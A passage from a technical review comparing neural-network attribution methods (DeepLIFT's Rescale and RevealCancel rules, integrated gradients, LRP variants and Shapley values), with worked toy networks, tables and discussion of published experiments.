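The problem arises where those inputs meet, because the Rescale rule computes one ratio for a nonlinearity and applies it to every contribution that feeds into that nonlinearity. In network A, the bias takes effect at the output unit, after x1's contribution of 3 and x2's contribution of −1 have been combined, so the ratio of 0.5 halves both. In network B, the bias takes effect at a unit that only x1 feeds, so it reduces x1's contribution from 3 to 2 and leaves x2's at −1.

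*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied layer by layer, which helps explain the difference. At network B's output unit, the values of the two hidden units move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Their difference z rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the output ReLU stays on throughout.

But when the *inputs* move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the hidden units follow a different path. The first unit stays at zero for a third of the way while the second is already rising, so z falls to −1/3 before it climbs to 1. The output ReLU is active for only the second half of this path, so integrated gradients halves the gradient.

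The scores (2, −1) are still a defensible division of the output, because integrating gradients along another path would give exactly these scores. That path first raises x1 alone from 0 to 1, then moves both inputs in a straight line to (3, 1). The objection here is that the position of a bias determines the path, although the user has no reason to prefer one path to the other.

The one-variable formula can also mislead people who write about DeepLIFT. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains image models in terms of concepts, defines the multiplier between units in neighbouring layers as the upper unit's change divided by the lower unit's change. If the upper unit has several inputs, this definition credits each one with the upper unit's whole change. In network A's linear step, z rises by 2, so both ReLUs would get 2 instead of 3 and −1. DeepLIFT's Linear rule avoids this by using the weight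 as the multiplier.

### How far the objection applies to LRP

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives A and B different scores, but this depends on the LRP rule. If the denominator of the ε-rule includes the bias and the stabiliser is negligible, LRP equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. Because gradients are implementation invariant, LRP then gives (3, −1) on both networks.

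Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs share all the relevance. The output unit then divides its relevance of 1 in the ratio 3 to −1 in network A and 2 to −1 in network B.

| Method | Network A | Network B | Sums to the change in output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | No |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | No |
| LRP, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | Yes |
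| DeepLIFT Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | Yes |

DeepLIFT's other rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, gives (1.5, −0.5) on both networks.

Batch normalisation raises the same problem in practice. Suppose such a layer adds 2 to x1 before a unit sums it with x2, and both inputs are 1. An LRP rule that ignores biases splits the unit's relevance 3 to 1 between x1 and x2. If a programmer merges the normalisation into the unit, the added 2 becomes part of the unit's bias and the split becomes 1 to 1.

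People who use LRP therefore often rewrite the network first. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes fusing each normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) uses the term canonization for the general strategy of replacing a network with an equivalent one that lacks the components a rule handles badly.

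Canonization can change the scores only because the rules are not implementation invariant. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes this and specifies how its experiments handled batch normalisation, which readers need to know to reproduce such scores. Merging adjacent linear steps does not affect the Rescale rule, or the ε-rule with the bias in the denominator, because both pass scores through linear steps using only the weights.

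Products can cause the same failure. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), if an LRP rule splits relevance equally at each multiplication in x1·x2·x3, x3 gets half of the relevance when the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, but a quarter when it multiplies x2 and x3 first.

### What a single backward pass saves

The main argument for accepting these failures is that the modified rules take less computation. The Rescale rule needs a forward pass on the baseline, a forward pass on the input and one backward pass. If many inputs share a baseline, the baseline pass needs to run only once. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 backward passes to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total.

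Greater accuracy takes proportionally more computation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts integrated gradients to follow a causal graph of the inputs, reports that the error in the sum is inversely proportional to the number of points. Ordinary integrated gradients behaves similarly on network A. Five evenly spaced points give a sum of 1.2, and 25 points give 1.04, which reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.04.

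The extra computation matters most when attributions are part of training. A developer can penalise a network for relying on unwanted inputs, but must then compute attributions at every training step. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, cite a report by Liu and Avci that using integrated gradients in this way made training thirty times slower.

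Hesse and colleagues avoid the choice between speed and invariance by changing the network. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input, which takes a single backward pass. More generally, suppose that multiplying the input by any positive α multiplies the output by αᵏ. They prove that

IGi = (1/k) · xi · ∂f/∂xi

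For x1·x2 at (1, 1), k is 2 and gradient × input is (1, 1), so the formula gives the familiar (0.5, 0.5).

In bias-free ReLU networks with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients, so its failure of invariance also disappears. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the biases had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy in two application areas. But this only helps developers who can train the network without biases and want a zero baseline. Deleting the biases from a finished network would change the function they want to explain.

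### When does invariance matter to a user?

Invariance matters most to someone who compares networks. If an engineer retrains a model or rewrites it to run faster, and one input's Rescale score rises from 1.5 to 2, the model may now depend more on that input, or a bias may just have moved within the network. Invariance also matters when people are owed reasons for a decision, because two insurers whose networks compute identical premiums should not give a customer different explanations.

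The lack of implementation invariance matters less to someone who compares many inputs to one fixed network, because the implementation stays the same. A researcher who studies how a particular network reaches its output may even want scores that depend on how its hidden units are arranged. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), by DeepLIFT's developers, reports that DeepLIFT gave the best empirical results for scoring hidden units and ran faster than a version of integrated gradients. The developers conceded that users might not always prefer DeepLIFT because it lacks this invariance. Their default settings combined the Rescale and RevealCancel rules, so the results do not show how Rescale performs alone.

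Invariance also guarantees less than its name may suggest. *Causal Integrated Gradients* states that, for its own method, invariance compares two models under the same explanation set-up, and that changing the set-up should change the scores. In ordinary integrated gradients, the set-up includes the baseline. Invariant scores can also be inaccurate. For example, gradient × input is invariant, but it gives every input a score of zero in the saturated network.

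### The Sensitivity-n test

Network B proves that Rescale can differ from integrated gradients, but a constructed example cannot show how much they differ in trained networks. The most influential evidence on that comes from Ancona and colleagues, in the same experiment that revealed ε-LRP's problems with the sigmoid. They defined a property called Sensitivity-n, which a method has if, for every set of n inputs, the attributions of those inputs sum to the change in the output when they are all set to zero. If n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If n is 1, each attribution must equal the change in the output when that input alone is set to zero, which is how the occlusion method scores inputs.

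No set of scores can satisfy these requirements for every n on network A. At (3, 1) the output is 1. Removing x1 lowers it to 0, so x1 needs a score of 1. Removing x2 raises it to 2, so x2 needs a score of −1. Removing both lowers it to 0, so the scores must sum to 1, but 1 and −1 sum to 0.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared all pass for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the inputs tested. In a linear model, each method scores an input as its weight times its value, and the scores for any set of inputs add up to the effect of removing that set. They argue that a nonlinear model must have two inputs for which removing both has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and a single score for each input cannot match both the joint and the separate effects.

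That last argument is slightly too strong. The function x1² + x2² is nonlinear, but its inputs do not interact, and integrated gradients gives x1² and x2², which pass the test for every n. (Gradient × input gives twice those scores and fails, so this example does not contradict the theorem about all the methods together.) Interactions between inputs make the test impossible to pass.

Perfect scores were unattainable, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came by computing the Pearson correlation between summed attributions and output changes over random sets of inputs. They used the same sampling on MNIST and three other datasets, and varied the set size n from one input to about 80% of the inputs.

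| Data | Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Fully connected and convolutional, each with four activation functions | 97.9% to 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | Convolutional, with ReLUs | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% on the images used |
| IMDB, film reviews | Shallow fully connected network, and an LSTM | 87.3% for both |

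An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and uses gates to control what it remembers.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients performed very similarly in most of these settings, especially on simple models, and Ancona and colleagues concluded that Rescale is a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients. On the shallow review network, all the methods agreed, with nearly perfect correlations for almost every number n of removed inputs, because each word contributed almost independently of the others. Occlusion was best at predicting the effect of removing a few inputs and got steadily worse as more were removed.

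This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the test compares each method with the changes in the output, and two methods could do equally well with different attribution scores. The correlation also stays the same if a method doubles all its scores. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, so agreement between two of them there is little evidence that they are accurate. On MNIST, the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, so "removing" a pixel by setting it to zero turned it mid-grey, even if it was part of the background.

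### Where the agreement broke down

The clear exception was the LSTM, whose gates multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the cause with ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the two factors are 2 and 1, and the output rises from 0 to 2. Their implementation keeps the ordinary derivative for the product, so each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor. The scores are then 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x1 and 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 for x2, which sum to 4, twice the actual change. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2. Ancona and colleagues therefore advised against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks that multiply activations.

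Later statements about the agreement mostly repeat earlier findings. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) says, based on earlier papers, that the two methods behave remarkably similarly in practice. The *deep lift* documentation page for Captum, a software library of attribution methods, describes Rescale's quality as comparable to that of integrated gradients and recommends Rescale for large datasets because it is much faster. The page cites Ancona and colleagues as the source of its gradient formulation.

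More recent theory does not establish a general equivalence either. Sarpong and Commey write in their 2026 survey that, in networks made of linear layers and simple nonlinearities, Rescale and integrated gradients coincide as the difference between input and baseline becomes very small. Where the function is smooth, this follows because both methods then reduce to the gradient times that difference. The result does not cover differences of ordinary size.

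They also write that DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's multipliers to approximate Shapley values, is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. Network B is a counterexample if the multipliers come from the Rescale rule, because DeepSHAP then gives (2, −1) and the Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5).

Deng and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients, Shapley values and Rescale all meet their three principles for dividing a model's output faithfully. But their theorem for Rescale covers only one layer at a time, and their numerical checks left out every method that passes scores back through the layers. At each layer of A and B, Rescale divides the change exactly as integrated gradients would, but the scores for the two whole networks still differ.

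## What changes when positive and negative contributions are kept apart?

The Rescale rule gives each nonlinearity a single multiplier for both the contributions that push the unit up and those that push it down. In the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues also introduced RevealCancel, which gives the two groups separate multipliers. They did so because two inputs can cancel each other inside a hidden unit, and a single multiplier may then hide that both matter.

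### Cancellation inside a minimum

Their example is a small network that outputs the smaller of two positive inputs:

o = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

If i1 is larger, the ReLU outputs i1 − i2, and subtracting this from i1 leaves i2. If i2 is larger, the ReLU outputs 0, so the final output is i1.

Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The input i1 adds 3 to the output directly and subtracts 3 through the ReLU, so Rescale gives it a score of 0. The input i2 affects the output only through the ReLU, and the two minus signs on that path cancel, so its score is +1.

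At (1, 3) the attributions are (1, 0), so the smaller input always gets all the credit, as it does with gradient × input and integrated gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, because the effect of i2 depends on i1. If i1 had stayed at 0, raising i2 from 0 to 1 would have left the ReLU off and the output at 0. Each input's Shapley value is 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers subjective, but there is some evidence about which one people prefer. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked 52 people to divide the credit among three men who were paid according to the highest score among them. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas a method that credited only the winner would give him all $5. The participants' answers agreed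 much better with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT, which did not yet treat positive and negative contributions separately. However, people's views about fair pay may not be a good guide to how a network uses pixels.

### The sign-dependent Linear rule

DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative contributions apart by writing the change in every unit as the sum of a positive part and a negative part, Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻. One of the parts is zero for an input to the network, but a hidden unit can have both. For example, a ReLU might rise by 2 because some inputs raise it by 2.5 and others lower it by 0.5.

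For a linear step y = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, the Linear rule sorts the terms by sign:

Δy⁺ = sum of the terms wi·Δxi that are positive

Δy⁻ = sum of the terms wi·Δxi that are negative

The multiplier is still the weight, but the sign of the whole term determines whether it contributes to Δy⁺ or Δy⁻. Suppose a hidden unit has the parts 2.5 and −0.5 and feeds y with a weight of 3. The whole term, 3 × 2 = 6, is positive, so both parts go into Δy⁺, as 7.5 and −1.5. With a weight of −3, both would go into Δy⁻, as −7.5 and 1.5. DeepLIFT therefore keeps opposite contributions apart at the unit's nonlinearity but combines them again when the unit's output enters the next linear step.

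If a unit's two parts cancel exactly, its term is zero and has no sign. Multipliers of zero would satisfy completeness, but they would cut off all the inputs behind those parts. Shrikumar and colleagues instead send half the weight to Δy⁺ and half to Δy⁻.

In the backward pass, the sorting means that an input x draws on both kinds of multiplier. Suppose that x feeds several units yj with weights wj. Its multiplier for a later unit t is

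m(x→t) = Σ wj·m(yj⁺→t) over the units where wj·Δx > 0, plus Σ wj·m(yj⁻→t) over the units where wj·Δx < 0

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) identifies this mixing as the reason DeepLIFT avoids a failure of several other modified rules, whose scores converge over many layers to a pattern that hardly depends on the later part of the network. In an experiment without the mixing, where positive weights handled only one kind of score and negative weights only the other, DeepLIFT's scores converged too, as the paper's theory had predicted.

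### The RevealCancel formulas

Now suppose that a nonlinearity y = f(z) has the baseline value z0 and that its input has changed by Δz⁺ and Δz⁻. RevealCancel measures the effect of each part twice, once when it is added alone and once when it is added after the other part, and takes the average:

Δy⁺ = ½·[f(z0 + Δz⁺) − f(z0)] + ½·[f(z) − f(z0 + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½·[f(z0 + Δz⁻) − f(z0)] + ½·[f(z) − f(z0 + Δz⁺)]

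Adding the two lines cancels the intermediate values and leaves f(z) − f(z0), so the rule is complete. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ for contributions that raised z and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ for those that lowered it. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, Δz⁺ and Δz⁻.

The table gives the calculation for the ReLU in the minimum network and for the output ReLUs of networks A and B, where A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). The input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0) for all three networks.

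| ReLU | z0 | Δz⁺ | Δz⁻ | f(z0) | f(z0 + Δz⁺) | f(z0 + Δz⁻) | f(z) | Δy⁺ | Δy⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Network A | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Network B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the minimum network, i1 raises the ReLU's output by 2.5. The last step subtracts this from the 3 that i1 adds directly, so i1 gets 0.5. The input i2 lowers the ReLU's output by 0.5, which raises the network's output by 0.5, so i2 also gets 0.5. These scores are the same as the Shapley values.

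Both rules can be drawn as paths on a plane with the positive part on one axis and the negative part on the other. Rescale follows the diagonal, adding both parts at a steady rate. RevealCancel averages two paths along the edges, one that adds the whole positive part first and one that adds the whole negative part first. In the minimum network, the diagonal does not pass through the point where i2 has risen and i1 has not, where the ReLU is off.

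The two rules give the same multipliers if all contributions to a nonlinearity have the same sign, because there is then only one part to add. They also agree if f is linear over the whole range that the formulas cover, for example if a ReLU is on at all four points. RevealCancel computes f at two extra points for each unit but still needs only one backward pass.

### Agreement on networks A and B

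On network A, x1 gets the whole positive part of the output and x2 the whole negative part, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5). The scores are the same on network B. The inner ReLU there turns x1's rise of 3 into a rise of 2, but x1 still gets all of Δy⁺, which is again 1.5. The Rescale rule gave (1.5, −0.5) on A but (2, −1) on B.

The agreement arises because each part in both networks comes from a single input, so adding a part has the same effect as switching on that input. RevealCancel therefore computes the network's exact Shapley values, which depend only on the function the network computes.

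This no longer holds with three inputs. For y = ReLU(a + b − c) at (1, 3, 2), with a baseline of zero, the parts are Δz⁺ = 4 and Δz⁻ = −2, which give Δy⁺ = ½·4 + ½·2 = 3 and Δy⁻ = ½·0 + ½·(2 − 4) = −1. Splitting the 3 between a and b in the ratio 1 to 3 and assigning the −1 to c gives the scores (0.75, 2.25, −1).

Now suppose the network computes the same sum in two linear steps, u = b − c and then z = a + u. Since u has risen by 3 − 2 = 1, the Linear rule puts both parts of u's change, 3 and −2, into Δz⁺. The ReLU then receives a positive part of 2 and no negative part, so its multiplier is 1 and the scores are (1, 3, −2).

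| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| RevealCancel, one linear step | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 |
| RevealCancel, two linear steps | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 0.83 | 2.33 | −1.17 |

RevealCancel is therefore not implementation invariant either. It is more fragile than Rescale in one respect, because merging two adjacent linear steps never changes the Rescale scores but here changes the RevealCancel scores of all three inputs. Merging batch normalisation or other linear layers before computing attributions can thus change the RevealCancel scores.

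### How closely does it approximate Shapley values?

In the one-step network, the RevealCancel scores are close to the Shapley values but not equal to them. The Shapley values cover every subset of the inputs, including the one where a and c are on and b is off. In that subset the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and a has no effect. RevealCancel leaves out this case because it always adds a and b together.

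This also means that the rule does not help with interactions between inputs that push in the same direction. Take y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline. Neither input alone turns the unit on, but together they raise its output to 1, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. But both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel reduces to Rescale and divides the output in proportion to the inputs, giving (0.25, 0.75). A network can represent "both features are present" in this way or with a cancellation like the one in the minimum network, and RevealCancel treats the two features equally only when the network uses the cancellation.

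The example also shows that the chain rule can combine exact Shapley values for each layer into wrong values for the whole function. The linear step on its own has Shapley values of 1 and 3, and the ReLU has only one input, so its Shapley value is its whole change. The chain rule combines these into (0.25, 0.75), which is wrong for the whole function. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) make the same point about RevealCancel in general in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. RevealCancel approximates Shapley values at each layer separately, but the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values.

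*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* describes how RevealCancel divides a product of inputs within one layer. If the product contains inputs from both groups, RevealCancel gives half of it to the inputs that push up and half to those that push down. It then divides each half among the group's inputs in proportion to their exponents, as Rescale does for the whole product. For example, if x1 pushes up and x2 pushes down, Rescale gives one third of x1·x2² to x1 and two thirds to x2, while RevealCancel gives each input half, as Shapley values do.

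The paper concludes that RevealCancel is closer to Shapley values than Rescale. This holds for products of one input from each group, but not always for products of more inputs. For x1·x2·x3², where only x2 contributes negatively, the methods divide the product as follows.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| RevealCancel | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

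The absolute errors add up to one third for both rules. RevealCancel gives x2 too much because x2 is alone in its group.

Users can get better estimates of Shapley values by using more computation. Ancona and colleagues proposed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) for this purpose. For each possible number of other inputs that are on, DASP treats the choice of those inputs as random and passes means and variances through the network to estimate how much one further input would change the output on average. The number of network evaluations grows polynomially with the number of inputs rather than exponentially. According to the review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DASP's estimates had a lower bias than DeepLIFT's in an empirical study, but DeepLIFT needs only a constant number of evaluations however many inputs there are.

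### When the cancelled contributions are noise

RevealCancel can also assign nonzero scores when a neuron's output is the same as at the baseline. Suppose a ReLU has a threshold of 2, so that z0 = −2, and its contributions add up to +3 and −2. The total of +1 is too small to reach the threshold, so the output stays at 0. The positive part alone would have raised the output to 1, so RevealCancel assigns Δy⁺ = ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5 and Δy⁻ = ½·0 + ½·(0 − 1) = −0.5. Rescale assigns 0 to both parts.

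These scores can grow large in a unit with many inputs. If the positive contributions to the same ReLU add up to 50 and the negative ones to −49, the total is still +1 and the output is still 0. But the positive part alone would have raised the output to 48, so RevealCancel assigns +24 to the positive part and −24 to the negative part. The size of the scores then depends on how much was cancelled rather than on the change in the unit's output.

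Whether this is a fault depends on what the contributions mean. If the −2 comes from a feature that suppresses the effect of the +3, then 0.5 and −0.5 are informative, and Rescale hides the suppression. If the unit detects a pattern that is absent from the input, its contributions may be accidental partial matches, and a score of 0 is more useful. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale where input below a threshold is noise. Each rule gives the same scores in both cases because the contributions are numerically identical.

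A user can find out whether cancellation affects a particular prediction by computing both Rescale and RevealCancel scores, which takes two backward passes. Sarpong and Commey warn that a disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods share settings such as the baseline and the path, and that users should first check that both explain the same output. Rescale and RevealCancel can share the output and the baseline, so any difference between them comes from the order in which they add the positive and negative parts. A large difference means that opposite contributions meet at a bend in an activation function somewhere in the network, but it does not show whether those contributions are signal or noise.

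### Erasing pixels from digits

The 2017 paper tested the rules on trained networks, and the results differed between images and DNA. The image network had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected (dense) layer. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to a small patch of the layer below, while each unit in a dense layer receives input from the whole layer below. The network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

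The pixel-erasing test aimed to turn one digit into another. Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the network assigned to the two digits. They repeated this on 1,000 test images, and the published results include turning an 8 into a 3 and into a 6.

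Using RevealCancel at every layer shifted the log-odds further towards the target digit than using gradient × input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at ReLUs). Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

The test suits a method that measures contributions from a baseline, because erased pixels are set to zero, which is both the baseline value and the background colour. It also erases many pixels at once, so a method does badly if it misses pixels that matter only in combination. This makes it a reasonable test of what RevealCancel is supposed to add, but it covers only one small network.

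Lundberg and Lee repeated the comparison between 8 and 3 on 20 random images, again erasing 20% of the pixels. The newer version of DeepLIFT, changed to match Shapley values more closely, outperformed the original. They interpreted the result as support for better Shapley estimates in general. But they used the same trained network and the same pair of digits as the DeepLIFT paper, so their result adds little independent evidence. They also tested their own sampling method, Kernel SHAP, with 50,000 samples.

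### Two motifs in simulated DNA

For the second experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and planted the binding patterns, or motifs, of two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. Each motif present appeared one to three times, at random positions. The network had two convolutional layers, a layer that averaged over all positions, and a dense layer. It had three outputs, for "both motifs present", "GATA1 present" and "TAL1 present".

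They then found the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the scores of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores for the TAL1 output and low scores for the GATA1 output, with stronger matches scoring higher. For the output "both motifs present", it should score both motifs highly, and more highly when they occur together.

Cancellation could matter for that output because it resembles a minimum, in that it should be high only if both motifs are present. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less even though both motifs were present. Using RevealCancel in the dense layer corrected this. Guided backpropagation also avoided this error, but it wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 output.

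When a sequence contained several copies of TAL1, RevealCancel divided the credit for the motif among them, so the scores fell into distinct tiers. A low score for one copy may therefore mean only that there are other copies, which matters when comparing scores across sequences.

RevealCancel at every layer was noisier than a hybrid that used it only in the dense layer and used Rescale in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that this is because the convolutional layers act as motif detectors. Most detectors find nothing at most positions, and contributions to a detector that finds nothing should not receive credit. The dense layer combines the detectors' outputs, so contributions that cancel there are more likely to come from real motifs. They judged the noise from scatter plots and an example sequence rather than a numerical measure, and they did not test the explanation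 separately.

The hybrid had the opposite effect on MNIST, where Rescale layers made the results worse. A likely reason is the difference in baselines. In an image of a digit, most pixels are background and equal the baseline, so a convolutional unit over an empty area receives no contributions. In the DNA experiment, the baseline at each position was the expected frequency of the four letters, 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. If the letter is A, its value rises by 0.7, while C and G fall by 0.2 each and T falls by 0.3. Every position therefore differs from the baseline in both directions, so even a convolutional unit whose pattern is absent receives positive and negative contributions, which RevealCancel can separate.

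These results explain the settings in kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the package released with the paper. Its "GenomicsDefault" option applies RevealCancel to dense layers and Rescale to convolutional layers, while its MNIST example uses RevealCancel throughout. The evidence for the genomics default is thus largely a simulation with two motifs and a small network, plus a plausible account of what convolutional layers do.

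### Later tests and current practice

Most later comparisons include only Rescale, because most software libraries lack RevealCancel. An exception is innsight, a package for the statistical language R that offers both rules and uses Rescale by default. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes the package. Koenen and Wright used it for the simulations in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, which provide the best independent evidence on RevealCancel so far.

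They generated tables of data in which the true contribution of every variable was known. The outcome was the sum of a separate effect from each of 12 variables, plus random noise. Four variables had weak effects, four medium and four strong. They trained 200 networks, each with three dense hidden layers of ReLUs, and measured how well each method's scores for a variable correlated with the variable's true effects across 1,000 test cases.

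Methods that use a baseline, including integrated gradients and both versions of DeepLIFT, generally recovered the effects well. RevealCancel was outstanding, especially for variables with two values or a few categories. Its combination with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, was also outstanding.

Another simulation had 20 variables, only ten of which affected the outcome, and tested whether each method ranked those ten highest in each case. DeepSHAP with RevealCancel was the most reliable Shapley-based method. With large samples and nonlinear effects, it also outperformed plain gradients, which were otherwise very good at this task. Methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse, so part of the advantage came from averaging over baselines rather than from RevealCancel.

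This result is encouraging for RevealCancel, but the study did not test the rule on the interactions it was designed to handle. The true effects were additive, so the data contained nothing like a minimum or a pair of cooperating motifs. The benefit must have come from how the trained networks represented simple effects. For example, a dense network may build the effect of one variable from hidden units that partly cancel each other.

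The networks also had no convolutional layers, so the simulations could not test for the noise that led to the hybrid. The simulations compared scores with the process that generated the data, not with what each network had learned. The networks in the first simulation explained only about 60% to 81% of the variation in the outcome, so a score could differ from the true effect and still describe the network correctly.

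In genomics, the hybrid is no longer the obvious choice. The current toolkit tangermeme applies Rescale at all nonlinear layers, including the dense ones, according to its *Tutorial A3*. Its baselines are shuffled copies of the sequence that keep the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of letters, and its examples typically average the scores over 20 copies. The tutorial describes this as a well-used way to calculate attributions but does not compare Rescale with RevealCancel, so the change in practice is not evidence that Rescale works better.

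Averaging Rescale scores over several baselines can sometimes make up for the lack of RevealCancel. In the minimum network at (3, 1), the baseline (0, 1) differs from the input only in i1 and gives Rescale scores of (1, 0). The baseline (3, 0) differs only in i2 and gives (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as RevealCancel gives. But this works only if some baselines keep one feature while removing the other, and shuffling a DNA sequence to make a baseline tends to destroy all its motifs at once.

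By default, tangermeme also warns the user if the scores do not add up to the change in output. That check cannot detect a cancellation problem, because Rescale's (0, 1) and RevealCancel's (0.5, 0.5) both sum to 1. A researcher looking for cooperating motifs can instead use tangermeme to shuffle only the region around one motif and leave the other intact. The scores then measure how much that motif adds when the other is already present.

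## What happens when negative contributions are weighted down or dropped?

RevealCancel separates positive and negative contributions to keep both, but several other rules separate them to give the negative ones less weight or none. These rules became popular for image models because their heat maps look clean and tend to highlight recognisable objects. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* says that filtering out negative information helps focus on the parts of the image where the model detects the class. But under these rules, an input that lowers the output may get a score of zero, as x2 can in network A, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)).

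### Why the basic LRP rule gives noisy maps

The basic LRP rule, which divides relevance in proportion to contributions, inflates scores when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a ReLU receives contributions of 10.1 and −10, so its activation is 0.1. If its relevance is also 0.1, the rule passes down scores of 10.1 and −10. This can happen at many units in every layer of a deep image network, which leaves a speckle of large positive and negative scores.

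The inflation at one unit is the sum of the absolute values of all the scores it passes down, divided by the absolute value of its relevance. This ratio is 201 in this example and 5 for network A's output unit, where the contributions are 3 and −1 and the bias is −1.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, explain that the noise arises because the rule is equivalent to gradient × input, and gradients in deep networks are often noisy. The stabiliser in the ε-rule damps weak or contradictory contributions, but it also absorbs relevance. The αβ-rule was meant to limit the inflation without losing relevance in this way.

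### The αβ-rule

Bach and colleagues introduced the αβ-rule in the same 2015 paper as the ε-rule. In the form most common today, it is

R(i←j) = (α · z⁺ij / z⁺j − β · z⁻ij / z⁻j) × Rj, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ij is the size of input i's contribution to unit j if that contribution is positive, and z⁻ij is its size if it is negative. Each is zero otherwise. The denominators z⁺j and z⁻j are the totals for each sign. The positive contributions together receive α·Rj and the negative ones −β·Rj, which add up to Rj.

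Each denominator contains terms of only one sign, so they cannot cancel. With α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute values of the scores sum to at most three times the unit's relevance, however closely the positive and negative contributions balance.

In network A, x1 makes the only positive contribution to the output unit and receives 2. The negative share of −1 is divided between x2 and the bias, whose contributions are both −1, so the scores are (2, −0.5). If a program leaves the bias out of the denominator, x2 receives the whole negative share and the scores are (2, −1). (The inner ReLUs act directly on the inputs, so they pass their scores on unchanged.)

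The score of −0.5 equals x2's integrated gradient only by coincidence. If x1 rises from 3 to 5, x2 still lowers the output by 1, from 4 to 3. But the output unit's relevance is now 3, so x2's score triples to −1.5. The αβ-rule gives negative contributions a fixed fraction of the output, so their scores do not measure how much they lowered the output.

The original formula kept the signs of the negative terms and required α + β = 1. Under that convention, the usual setting is α = 2 and β = −1. Bach and colleagues' example of α = β = ½ gives network A scores of (0.5, 0.25), so x2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Anyone copying β from a paper therefore needs to check which convention it uses.

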